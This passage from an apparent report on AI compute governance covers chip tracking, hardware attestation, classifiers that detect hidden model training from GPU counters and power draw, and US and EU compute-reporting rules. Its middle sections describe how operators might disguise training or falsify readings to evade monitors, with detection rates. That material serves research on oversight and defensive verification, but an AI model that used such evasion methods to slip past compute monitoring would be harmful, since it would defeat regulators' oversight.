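In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the act, replied that NVIDIA representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) repeats his account from MIT Technology Review. The claim rests on Foster's recollection, because the representatives put nothing in writing and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's questions.

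The text of the bill is a better answer to the association, because it requires only techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law and it allows audits, which already exist. The objection is stronger against locating chips by signal delay. NVIDIA's plan to require Fleet Intelligence suggests that tracking works with customers who cooperate, but a smuggler would try to defeat it. Shepardson and colleagues mention a more ordinary concern, that the act could bring NVIDIA new compliance costs and reporting obligations.

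NVIDIA has also objected to trackers in the hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* quotes the company as saying, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products." Fleet Intelligence is at least not secret, because the customer installs it and NVIDIA publishes the program's source code so that outsiders can see what it collects.

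The privacy objections that Ansari collects apply to compute monitoring generally. Monitoring can expose personal data and commercial secrets, and sending records from Europe to the United States raises questions under data protection law. An oppressive government could misuse a chip registry. Countries that import chips worry about American control, especially if the same mechanism that locates a chip could later disable it. Fleet Intelligence also sends a cluster's size and utilisation to the company that sells its owner the chips.

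Researchers have proposed technical responses, such as location checks that don't identify the chip's owner and proofs that reveal only whether a rule was met. Ansari accepts that these help but argues that each weakens verification somewhat. On the question of who controls the chips, he cites a proposal to require several governments' approval before a chip could carry out certain operations, but nobody has yet designed this in detail. Checking a compute report requires knowing the chips' identities and rough location but not being able to switch them off, so a regulator can avoid part of the dispute by not asking for that power.

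### Three guarantees for trustworthy readings

Knowing which chips are in a cluster still doesn't make their readings true. Rahman and Tajdari, in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, set out three guarantees that their workload classifier would need if the operator itself might cheat. Each one blocks a different fraud:

| Guarantee | Fraud it blocks | What chips sold today offer |
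|---|---|---|
| Protected reading path: the monitor gets counter values from a source that the operator can't alter | Inventing readings | The H100 checks its firmware at start-up, but ordinary software can still reach the counters |
| Signed channel: a hardware key signs the readings, together with a fresh challenge | Substituting or replaying the readings of a permitted job | Chips have signing keys, but NVIDIA describes using them for firmware and configuration, not utilisation |
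| Verified monitoring software: the monitor proves that nobody has changed its code | Installing a monitor that reports all work as permitted | The code of NVIDIA's program is public, but NVIDIA describes no proof of which version a customer is running |

The last column is an inference from NVIDIA's descriptions and Ansari's survey. On that evidence, today's chips provide useful parts of all three guarantees but none in full. Rahman and Tajdari also treat the matching hardware as not yet built.

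The guarantees depend on one another, because a signature proves little if the operator's software can change a reading before the chip signs it. They are less urgent when a cloud provider monitors its tenants, because the provider controls the machines and can take the readings itself.

### Years to develop and years to spread

Ansari's paper sorts 20 hardware-level mechanisms by how close they are to use. Those that bear on chip identity and measurement fall out as follows:

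| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Analysis of trade data; physical inspection |
| Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Chip registry; location by signal delay in software; attestation built on existing commercial chips |
| Needs research and development | Metering of compute on the chip; attestation that withstands a state with physical access; tamper-resistant location hardware |

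Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that metering on the chip would take a total of five and a half to eight years, including four for the hardware to spread. If work had started when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026, enough chips would have the feature some time between late 2031 and 2034. The estimate does not cover the three guarantees, but any that need new circuits would also have to wait for new chips to replace old ones. In the meantime, a regulator would have to handle clusters that mix old and new chips, accepting signatures from the newer ones and relying on registries and inspections for the rest.

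In one design that Ansari describes, 10,000 small security blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100, but he doubts they could stay that small once engineers add defences against attacks that measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage. Another design puts a single guard processor in a sealed enclosure. This is easier to protect, but all the security depends on that one part, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.

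The protection needed depends on who might cheat. Ansari expects commercial companies mainly to try software tricks, which signed firmware can in principle stop. A well-funded group could attack individual chips with equipment already on the market. A state could take chips apart in a laboratory, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical. He worries more that a state would plant a flaw in the design or at the factory. For states he therefore proposes hardware that shows signs of tampering, which inspectors can look for later, and he does not expect any chip to be tamper-proof.

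Ansari also thinks governments may have limited time to require such features. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, so the governments that oversee them have unusual influence over what goes into the hardware. That influence will shrink if China or others build comparable factories before the features are ready.

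## Telling training from other work by chip counters and power draw

A regulator who trusts a cluster's chip list and readings may still not know what the chips are doing. A company could declare that 16,000 H100s only answer customers' requests while some of them train a model. Two experiments in 2026 tested whether an outsider could detect this, one using counters inside the chip and the other using a current probe on its power cables. Both methods identified the kind of work correctly more than 95 percent of the time when it wasn't disguised. Disguised training was harder to detect, especially when the classifier had no examples of similar disguises to learn from.

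### Traces of the backward pass and the weight update

Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference because of the backward pass. Rahman and Tajdari, who ran the counter experiment, argue that no operator can avoid the extra energy use without giving up the weight updates. But an outsider can't use this ratio directly without knowing the number of tokens, because a chip that runs inference on three million tokens uses roughly as much energy as one that trains on a million.

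The weight update is easier to recognise. The arithmetic units are busy during the forward and backward passes, but the update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so power draw dips briefly. This dip repeats with every training step. In a large cluster, power also drops when the chips stop computing to exchange results.

A classifier has to look at how chip readings change over time, because a single snapshot can't reliably separate training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari looked at how many operations an H100 performs for each byte it fetches from memory, and found that 101 of 286 non-training configurations fell within the range for training. Some of the closest matches came from language models processing prompts, which, like training, involves handling many tokens at once.

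### Counters on nine GPU models

Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine standard counters once a second, including power draw, temperature, utilisation and memory use. They ran 162 workloads on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200, for a total of 1,404 runs. The workloads included training, inference, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and graphics rendering.

A random forest classified 30-second windows of the runs, each described by 166 numbers, such as average power and whether memory use rose and fell at regular intervals. The forest consists of several hundred decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests learned from labelled examples, and the trees vote on the answer. The version meant for use first separates AI from other work, then training from inference. The second stage ignores absolute levels of power and memory, so that it learns the pattern of training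 rather than the characteristics of a particular chip or model.

The forest classified 98.2 percent of the windows correctly. Rahman and Tajdari put all the windows from a run in either the training set or the test set, because the forest might otherwise have classified test windows by their similarity to training windows from the same run. Accuracy stayed between 98 and 99 percent for window lengths from five seconds to two minutes.

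The classifier also worked on GPU models that were missing from its training data. When Rahman and Tajdari left out each of nine models in turn and tested on the omitted model, accuracy was 100 percent for eight and above 99 percent for the B200. The classifier was less accurate when trained on only one GPU model and tested on others, particularly when trained on a consumer card and tested on a data-centre chip. A regulator would therefore need examples from several kinds of chip, but not from every kind it monitors.

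### A current probe on one H200

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, by Gargiulo and Kulp, reports the experiment with an external probe. They fitted a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses changes in a current without touching the wire, to the power supply of one H200 and sampled the coil's output about 10 million times a second in five-second recordings.

Of the 930 ordinary recordings, 680 are of language models from 17 families, with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Each family has ten recordings of inference and ten of each of three ordinary forms of fine-tuning. The other 250 are of non-AI work, such as sorting and matrix multiplication, and of the chip idling.

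A two-stage random forest correctly sorted 97 percent of the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work, even though the data used to fit it included nothing from the model family being tested. Always guessing "training" would have scored 54.8 percent. The random forest also scored 0.955 out of 1 on a measure that weights the three classes equally, so the large share of training recordings doesn't explain the result. Accuracy was still about 95 percent when Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate 256-fold, which suggests that a cheaper instrument might be enough.

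The recordings include inference in which models read prompts, but none in which they write answers one token at a time. This gap is important because writing depends mainly on memory speed and loads the chip differently, and a company that serves customers does a great deal of it.

### Familiar and unfamiliar disguises

Both teams also tested training disguised as other work. Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds of tests, devising new disguises in each and then improving the classifier with examples of them. Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it detected 100 percent of further cases. Without any examples of disguised training, its detection rate ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the disguise.

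In practice, a regulator would have examples of some disguises but not of one a determined operator has just invented. To simulate this, Rahman and Tajdari gave the classifier examples of all but one family of disguises and tested it on the one left out. The average detection rate across 20 families was 92 percent, but it was 43 percent for the hardest, which assumed an evader who knew how the classifier worked. A regulator would therefore have good reason to keep its classifier secret.

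Detection was much better on machines with eight data-centre GPUs, where the same test gave detection rates of 99.6 to 100 percent. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to the traffic between the chips, which gives more signs of training and is hard to disguise. This result matters more for regulation than the 43 percent figure because developers train frontier models on many chips.

Gargiulo and Kulp made 680 more recordings, covering four ways to disguise training. Their classifier, given no examples of the disguise being tested, detected at least 99 percent of the training under three disguises and 48 to 88 percent under the fourth, depending on the model family. They then added a rule that flags the trace of a single weight update, and detection rose to at least 98 percent. The rule also increased false alarms by 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points on recordings they hadn't used to set it. Because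 they wrote the rule after seeing where the classifier failed, the 98 percent is weak evidence of how well it would detect a new disguise.

| | Chip counters | Current probe |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
| Hardware | Nine GPU models, up to eight GPUs at once | One H200 |
| Readings per second | 1 | About 10 million |
| Ordinary accuracy figure | 98.2% | 97% |
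| Hardest unfamiliar disguise | 43% detected | 48–88% detected, at least 98% with the added rule |
| Several chips at once | 99.6–100% detected | Not tested |
| Source of the readings | The operator's machine | An instrument the auditor can own |

Disguises also slow training. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the slowdown on four models and found that training lost between 28 and 69 percent of its speed. An operator might accept that for a small job, but it would be a serious delay for a run that already takes months. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the defender has the advantage. Their results on several chips support this, but they designed both the disguises and the classifier, and they invite others to try to defeat the classifier.

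### False alarms among 10,000 jobs

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if training is rare. Suppose a regulator screens 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training. The classifier detects 98 percent of the training jobs and wrongly flags 3 percent of the others, a rate close to the overall error in both experiments. It would flag 98 training jobs and 297 others, so about 75 percent of its alarms would be false.

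| | Jobs | Flagged as training |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 100 | 98 |
| Other work | 9,900 | 297 |
| Total | 10,000 | 395 |

Three out of four alarms would be false. If the training were as hard to detect as in the counters' worst case, the classifier would find 43 of the 100 training jobs, and 87 percent of its alarms would be false. At the higher detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 percent for half the alarms to be real.

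The regulator could reasonably request scheduler logs for all 297 false alarms, but it could hardly make 297 site visits. It can also set small jobs aside, because very few jobs come near the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which takes about 7 million H100 chip-hours to reach at 40 percent utilisation. It would still have to check whether several smaller jobs belonged to the same training run.

Continuous monitoring increases the number of false alarms. A classifier that checks a chip every 15 seconds gives 5,760 verdicts a day, and at a 3 percent error rate about 170 of those would be false alarms. A practical monitor has to wait for several suspicious windows close together and combine evidence from chips working on the same job.

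### Checking against declared work

A classifier can do badly on recordings unlike the examples it learned from. In a later test, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) applied two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to new recordings from an H200. The version whose examples included disguised training labelled every window of ordinary prompt reading as training. The version without such examples did so for only 2.4 percent of these windows, but it missed one hidden training run entirely. The new recordings came from a small model, with 168 million parameters, and a different measuring set-up, so these failures may not occur with large models. Even so, a regulator can't assume the 97 percent will carry over to its own equipment.

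Kimpson also tested whether the current matched the work the operator declared. The detector learned only from recordings of permitted work (here, reading prompts, generating tokens and idling). It raised an alarm when at least three of five consecutive windows looked suspicious. In about 13 hours of recordings, all made on one day, it found all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a typical delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

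That false-alarm rate was measured over 8.8 hours, almost all of them idle. Less than half an hour was token generation, which is too little to rule out several false alarms an hour when the chip is busy. Even one false alarm per 8.8 hours would add up to about 1,900 an hour across the 16,384 chips in the Llama 3.1 run if each had its own monitor.

An alarm from this detector also means only that the chip did something undeclared. Undeclared non-AI work, such as large matrix multiplications, kept the detector in alarm 99.8 percent of the time. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which inspectors must investigate but which doesn't establish a violation. The operator may have made a mistake or had a good reason to change the work.

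The method's weak point is the set of recordings that define permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the detector raised alarms during nearly all later idle time, so an inspector would notice that mistake. But a compromised set can make the detector miss training without raising unusual alarms. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the recordings being made and regularly test the detector with known training. They would also have to return on several days, because recordings from a single session led to alarms on 29 percent of ordinary token generation on other days. A commercial service that runs many models under changing demand would need far more recordings than this experiment, and nobody has measured how the effort would grow.

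### One meter for a whole building

One meter on a building's power supply would be much easier to install than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Their program searches the power readings for a rhythm of about one cycle a second and tracks it as it drifts, because slow machines and hot weather change the pace of a real run. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, the program detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training in five-minute observations, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

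Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The most successful escaped detection in 13 percent of runs after a full day, with the detector raising false alarms in about 0.1 percent of runs. In a small test on real training, this method needed 93 percent more computation to reach the same result.

All the power readings came from a model of a data centre, because companies don't publish such measurements. The assumed rhythm is a particular concern because each step in Meta's test on 98,000 GPUs took about 20 seconds, far longer than the cycles the program searches for. Faster cycles within each step might still be visible, but the simulation doesn't establish this. A building may also have equipment that smooths its power consumption to protect the grid, as Meta's cluster does. The auditor would then need a meter between that equipment and the chips.

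Other work can have a similar rhythm to training. Kimpson and colleagues mention large batches of inference, such as when a company tests its own model on thousands of questions. If small training runs are allowed in the building, they would show the rhythm too, and it would be hard to tell from the meter how large each run was.

Power consumption measured from outside the facility reveals even less. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify international AI agreements, estimates that a facility with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. An electricity company would notice a load of that size, but other large consumers draw as much.

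Power readings also reveal the kind of work much better than the amount. The energy used per operation depends on the number format, the chip's voltage and the data, none of which a meter shows. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured these effects on A100s and calculated how much computation could be hidden from a perfect power meter. In the worst case, it was 116 percent of the most the machine could have done in the declared number format, which is possible because hidden work may use a faster format. They found an actual schedule that hid at least 41 percent.

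The limit falls to about 6 percent if the verifier can rerun the declared work under the same conditions and the operator accepts the tightest restrictions in the study. On the 16,384 chips of the Llama 3.1 run, that would still allow about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 54 days, almost half the European threshold. A regulator therefore can't use power readings to replace the utilisation term in the compute formula.

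### Counters or an auditor's own probe

Counters are by far the cheaper choice because every recent NVIDIA GPU already has them, and reading them once a second doesn't slow the work. But the classifier's results hold only if the counter values are true, and hardware can't yet guarantee that. *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, the Manifund project page for the follow-up to the counter study, explains that an evader could feed the classifier false readings and proposes measuring with separate hardware instead.

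*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) describes another approach, in which the verifier runs small tasks on the GPU and measures how long they take and how quickly memory responds, since other work on the chip slows both. This avoids relying on the vendor's counters, but the tasks still run on the operator's own hardware.

The auditor owns the probes, so the operator can change their readings only by changing how the chip works, which slows it down. But the auditor needs physical access and probably a permanent presence on site. At Kimpson's sampling rate, which was 50 times lower than Gargiulo and Kulp's, 16,384 probes would also produce over 500 terabytes of raw readings a day. The auditor could reduce this by analysing the readings next to the machine and keeping only the results. That would also limit what leaves the building, since detailed power readings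 can expose parts of a model's design.

Large training runs occupy many chips, so an auditor may not need to probe every chip. If one chip in ten were doing undeclared training, probing 50 chips at random would have a 99.5 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). The operator must not know in advance which chips the auditor will choose, and the calculation covers only chips the auditor knows about.

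Auditors can also check counters and external meters against each other. Rahman and Tajdari connected a cheap smart plug to a desktop computer during 49 runs and compared its readings with the GPU's own power counter. For ordinary work, the two readings rose and fell almost watt for watt. In several of the disguised runs, the rest of the computer drew 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts in ordinary AI and scientific work. The plug recorded this extra consumption, but the GPU's counters did not. A regulator could start with counters and a few meters per building, and send an auditor with a probe where the readings don't match.

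Neither experiment closely resembled a real cluster. The counter study used at most eight GPUs at once, all made by NVIDIA, and did not include services with many simultaneous users. The probe study used one chip, so it can't show whether the same classifier would work on another H200, let alone on Google's or Huawei's chips. Detection could be easier on larger systems, because training spread over thousands of chips needs constant communication between them, but neither team has tested that.

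### Training as a category

Even a perfect classifier would identify only what a chip is doing at the moment, which may not be what a regulator needs to know. In reinforcement learning, it would correctly label the chips that generate answers as doing inference. But their work helps to make the model and, as with Llama 3's rejection sampling, can take more arithmetic than the training itself. A regulator who counted only the chip-hours labelled "training" could therefore miss most of the computation used to make the model.

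The category of training is also too broad, because it includes work that no compute threshold is aimed at, such as a customer spending an hour adapting a small model to answer questions about insurance. Different kinds of training leave different traces. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* (2026) describes a detector that learned only from power readings of Llama models in training. It classed the training of Qwen, another family of large language models, as similar, and the training of an image-recognition network as clearly different. The training of BERT, an older and smaller type of language model, fell near the boundary.

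Kimpson asks whether the work matches what the operator declared, which avoids having to define training. But an operator would then have to declare reinforcement learning with all its parts, and inspectors would need recordings of a mixture of work that changes during the run. Neither Kimpson's recordings nor Gargiulo and Kulp's include any reinforcement learning.

Classification is most useful when a company's declaration is simple. If the company says a cluster only serves customers, signs of repeated weight updates are a good reason to ask for the job logs. In a cluster declared to do reinforcement learning, the same signs would only show which machines update the weights. Those machines have to send new weights to the ones generating answers, so the regulator might be able to use network and scheduler records to link the two groups and count their chip-hours together.

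## Compute reporting under United States and European Union rules

A regulator can demand job logs or network records only if it has the legal power to do so. The United States began setting up compute reporting through an executive order in 2023 but dropped the attempt in January 2025. The European Union has a compute threshold in force, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that withhold their documentation. Both sets of rules cover totals, such as the computation used to train a model, and neither requires anyone to send a regulator continuous telemetry.

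### Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from two groups (Section 4.2; Federal Register, 2023). Developers of "dual-use foundation models" (large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security) had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous abilities and flaws. Anyone with a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

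Until the Commerce Department set its own thresholds, those in the order applied. Reporting covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. It also covered clusters that were housed in a single data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

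The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Each report would include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. The government would therefore have received provider reports, the second of the four grades of evidence, about foreign customers, but only self-reports from American developers.

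### The proposed rule of September 2024

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security started with a single mandatory survey of developers on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed to make the reporting regular. The draft in the Federal Register (2024) sets out the procedure:

1. Every quarter, a company emails the bureau if it is carrying out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, is acquiring a large cluster, or plans to do either within six months.
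2. The bureau sends questions, which the company must answer within 30 days.
3. If the answers are incomplete, the company has 14 days to correct them. It has seven days to answer any follow-up question.
4. A company that has reported once and then has nothing to report confirms this every quarter for seven quarters, after which it can stop.

The questions had to cover training activities and their security, the ownership and protection of model weights, red-team results, and other matters of safety or national security. The list did not include the location and computing power of clusters, which the order required companies to report. Because the list was open-ended, the bureau could have added questions about these, and about utilisation or interruption records. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, a company that failed to notify could be ordered to produce the information or be criminally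 prosecuted.

The bureau expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, and noted that the 10²⁶ threshold was higher than the compute used to train all or virtually all models then in use. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below that threshold. Meta's cluster of 24,000 GPUs could theoretically perform about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, a quarter of the cluster threshold, so on the published figures Meta would have had nothing to report about that run.

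The draft changed the definition of a cluster by raising the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second and no longer requiring the machines to be in a single data centre. The second change mattered for training spread across several buildings, like Meta's later test on 98,000 H100s. But the draft did not specify which number format to use when counting operations. Reaching the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s with 16-bit numbers and about 51,000 with 8-bit numbers, so Meta's test cluster would have been about 3 percent below the threshold at 16-bit but nearly twice the threshold at 8-bit.

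A company could also reach the training threshold without owning a reportable cluster. At 40 percent utilisation, 60,000 H100s perform 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks, but their combined peak at 16-bit precision is only about 60 percent of the cluster threshold. This is a good reason to have both tests. The cluster test also covers companies that own the hardware but haven't declared a training run.

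### Comments on the rule

Industry groups mainly objected to the workload. The bureau estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 hours per company if 15 companies had to report. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) called this a vast underestimate and asked for reports once or twice a year, with 60 days to answer questions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (*CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final*, 2024) asked for annual reports only, because each one would need staff from computing, testing, sales forecasting and legal teams. Neither group gave its own estimate.

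Reporting twice a year would have lost little information, because each notice covered plans for the next six months. Annual reports covering the same six months would have left a gap. A company could have planned a seven-week training run in August and finished it in October, and the bureau would not have learned of it until the following January.

Both groups also asked whether a company had to report the same cluster again every quarter. According to the draft's introduction, companies with no changes could send a simple notification, but the proposed legal text allowed this only for companies with no reportable activity. CCIA asked for a list of activities that would not count as training, and for consistent guidance on measuring compute. The draft defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, including reinforcement learning. It is unclear from this definition whether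 generating answers during reinforcement learning counts as training.

Supporters of stricter reporting wanted more information about hardware. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, proposed a registry of large clusters that would track individual GPUs. Data centres would report the type, number and total computing power of their chips, chipmakers would report large purchases, and developers would report which hardware they had used for each run. The bureau could then compare the three sets of reports, and later compare them with the results of checks built into the chips.

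The draft's main weakness was that a company decided for itself whether it had crossed a threshold and told the bureau by email. Chaudhry's proposal would have fixed this, because the bureau could have used the registry to find companies that had enough hardware for a reportable run but had sent no notice. The registry would not have shown what the chips were doing.

### Revocation in January 2025

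President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 cancelled orders and memoranda. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), which required officials to review all agency actions taken under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered American dominance in AI.

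The order that the proposed rule was meant to carry out therefore ended before Commerce had finalised the rule. The AGORA database of AI laws lists the rule as proposed but not enacted (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024), though its copy of the text dates from November 2024. No compute reports are due under the rule, because proposed rules are not binding.

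The bureau relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 for its authority, not on the order itself. The Act allows the president to require reports, make companies keep records and inspect their premises. These powers are much broader than the draft rule and could probably cover scheduler logs or an auditor's visit. A later president could try again to require reporting without a new statute, provided that Congress keeps renewing the Act.

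Commerce proposed the rule for cloud companies in January 2024 under both Biden's order and one from the first Trump administration, according to *Compute Monitoring*, a note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* (Lu, 2025). The earlier order, which concerned foreign misuse of American cloud services, is not on the January 2025 list of revoked orders. The duty to report training runs came from Biden's order, so it lost its legal basis when that order was revoked.

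### The AI Act's threshold and notification

The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American one. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. At 40 percent utilisation, that is about 7 million H100 chip-hours, compared with 70 million for the American threshold. Training Llama 3.1 405B took nearly four times the European threshold.

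The two thresholds also differ in scope, since the American draft applied to a single training run and the European one applies to all the computation that went into a model. A developer who trained a model in two runs of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP each would far exceed the European threshold but could have argued that neither run was reportable in the United States.

Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should estimate the total compute before a large pre-training run begins, so they can give notice before training starts. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. If the developer doesn't notify the Commission and the Commission learns of the model, the Commission can itself designate it as a model with systemic risk.

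The Commission accepts an error of 30 percent in these estimates, so a developer that honestly estimates 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used slightly more than the threshold of 10²⁵. Whether the developer has to notify the Commission also depends on this estimate, so the Commission may never see borderline cases unless it asks.

### Documentation, requests and evaluations

Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office or to national authorities on request. Annex XI lists the contents, which include the number of parameters, the computation used in training (for example in FLOP), the training time, and the energy consumption. If the energy consumption isn't known, the developer may estimate it from the computing resources used. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the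 market by then, such as Llama 3.1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

This documentation is more useful for checking compute than the American notices would have been. An official could do much of the regulator's calculation from the Llama example because the parameter count, training time and total computation are in one file. Annex XI also requires other relevant details of the training but does not specify the number of chips, chip-hours, utilisation or interruptions, so the official would have to ask for these.

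Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to test those models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the infrastructure they run on. These providers need good security records, but Article 55 does not require them to send readings from their chips to the Commission.

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model if that information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. They may get access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. If a developer refuses, or supplies misleading information, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual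 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Requests under Article 91 are the Commission's most likely route to telemetry. If a developer's documentation implies 20 percent utilisation while similar clusters achieve 35 to 40 percent, the Commission could request the scheduler log and a list of stops to check whether the reported total omits part of the run. It would have to state the purpose of the request and specify the information it wanted, so this power is suited to examining one run rather than monitoring a cluster continuously. Article 92 gives evaluators access to the model but does not mention the cluster that trained it.

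The Commission has been able to use these powers only since 2 August 2026, so it is too early to know how much detail it will demand about compute. The size of the fines gives developers a reason to cooperate, but officials who have only a developer's own documents can easily miss a wrong number if it is consistent across them.

### Energy reports from data centres

Data-centre operators in Europe already report on whole facilities under a different law, the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023. It covers sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, enough to power roughly 500 H100s at about 1 kilowatt each. Once a year, operators send figures to a European database, including the installed power of the equipment, the electricity used by the whole site and by the equipment alone, water use, waste heat, and data traffic. Sites used only for defence or civil protection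 are exempt.

A regulator could use these reports to find large facilities and estimate the most computing they could have done. If a site's equipment used 100 gigawatt-hours in a year and consisted entirely of H100s, it would have run for about 100 million chip-hours. At 40 percent utilisation, that is about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 14 times the AI Act's threshold. The site could have trained 14 models just below the threshold or one model far above it, or it could have trained no models and only served customers.

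Annual totals also don't show when the electricity was used, so they can't reveal the rhythm of training described in the last section. The directive covers only data centres in Europe, while the AI Act covers models offered in Europe wherever the developer trained them. For a model trained in Texas, the Commission would have the developer's estimate of energy use but no European energy report to compare it with.

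### Totals and telemetry

| Rule | What the company reports | When | Continuous telemetry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposed rule (never in force) | Training runs and clusters above the thresholds, then answers to questions | Every quarter | No |
| US plan for cloud companies (proposed) | Foreign customer's identity and the existence of a large training run | When such a run takes place | No |
| AI Act, Article 52 | That a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it | Within two weeks | No |
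| AI Act, Annex XI | Total compute, training time and energy | On request | No |
| AI Act, Article 91 | Further information needed to check compliance | On request | No, though a request could cover past logs |
| Energy Efficiency Directive | Energy and other totals for each data centre | Every year | No |

Reporting only totals limits what a leak can reveal. An hour-by-hour utilisation record would show rivals when a run failed, how quickly engineers repaired it and when a new model was nearly ready. But a total is easier to fake than a log, so a regulator that collects only totals has to trust the developer more or have an auditor inspect the detailed records on site.

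### Legal protection of secrets

Whether a company will hand over such records depends partly on what officials may do with them. Four legal protections matter most:

| Protection | Who may see the data | What may be published | What a leak costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | The agency that collects it; the section does not list which other officials may see it | Nothing confidential, unless the president finds that withholding it harms national defence | For a wilful leak, a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both |
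| Trade-secret exemption from freedom-of-information requests | The agency, which may refuse requests from the public | Parts of a record that no exemption covers | No penalty of its own |
| Trade Secrets Act | Federal officials who receive it in their work | Nothing it protects, unless another law authorises release | A fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and loss of the job |
| AI Act, Article 78 | The Commission, national authorities and people working for them; foreign regulators under a confidentiality agreement | No trade secrets or confidential business information | No penalty in the article; EU staff face discipline, and a company can sue the EU for damages |

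American freedom-of-information law allows anyone to request a federal agency's records. The trade-secret exemption lets the agency refuse but doesn't require it to, whereas the other two American laws forbid disclosure. CCIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce both wanted the rule to state that compute reports were exempt. The bureau had already promised to treat the reports as confidential under section 705, which would probably have been enough to refuse a request, but an explicit exemption would have spared companies a legal argument.

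The European Commission must publish a list of AI models with systemic risk while respecting trade secrets, but it has no duty to publish the compute totals in the models' documentation. It publishes energy data for whole countries and for the EU, and keeps the figures for individual data centres confidential. This protects operators but prevents outside researchers from comparing a company's claims with its electricity use.

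These penalties are all far smaller than the loss a leak could cause. If chips rent for $2 an hour, the chip-hours used to train Llama 3.1 405B are worth about $62 million, and knowing how a developer achieved high utilisation would be worth far more to rivals than the $10,000 an official could be fined. A European company could claim damages, but it would have to prove its loss and show that the leak caused it.

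Criminal law also does little to prevent carelessness or hacking. Section 705 punishes officials who leak wilfully, but the bureau proposed to collect the industry's most sensitive plans by email, and CCIA was right to object. CCIA also asked the bureau to collect as little data as possible and to describe its security measures. Article 78 has stricter written rules, under which authorities may request only strictly necessary data, must protect it against cyberattacks and must delete it when they no longer need it. Companies still have to trust the authorities to comply, so engineers have also designed ways to check records without companies handing them over.

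### Cloud providers as record keepers

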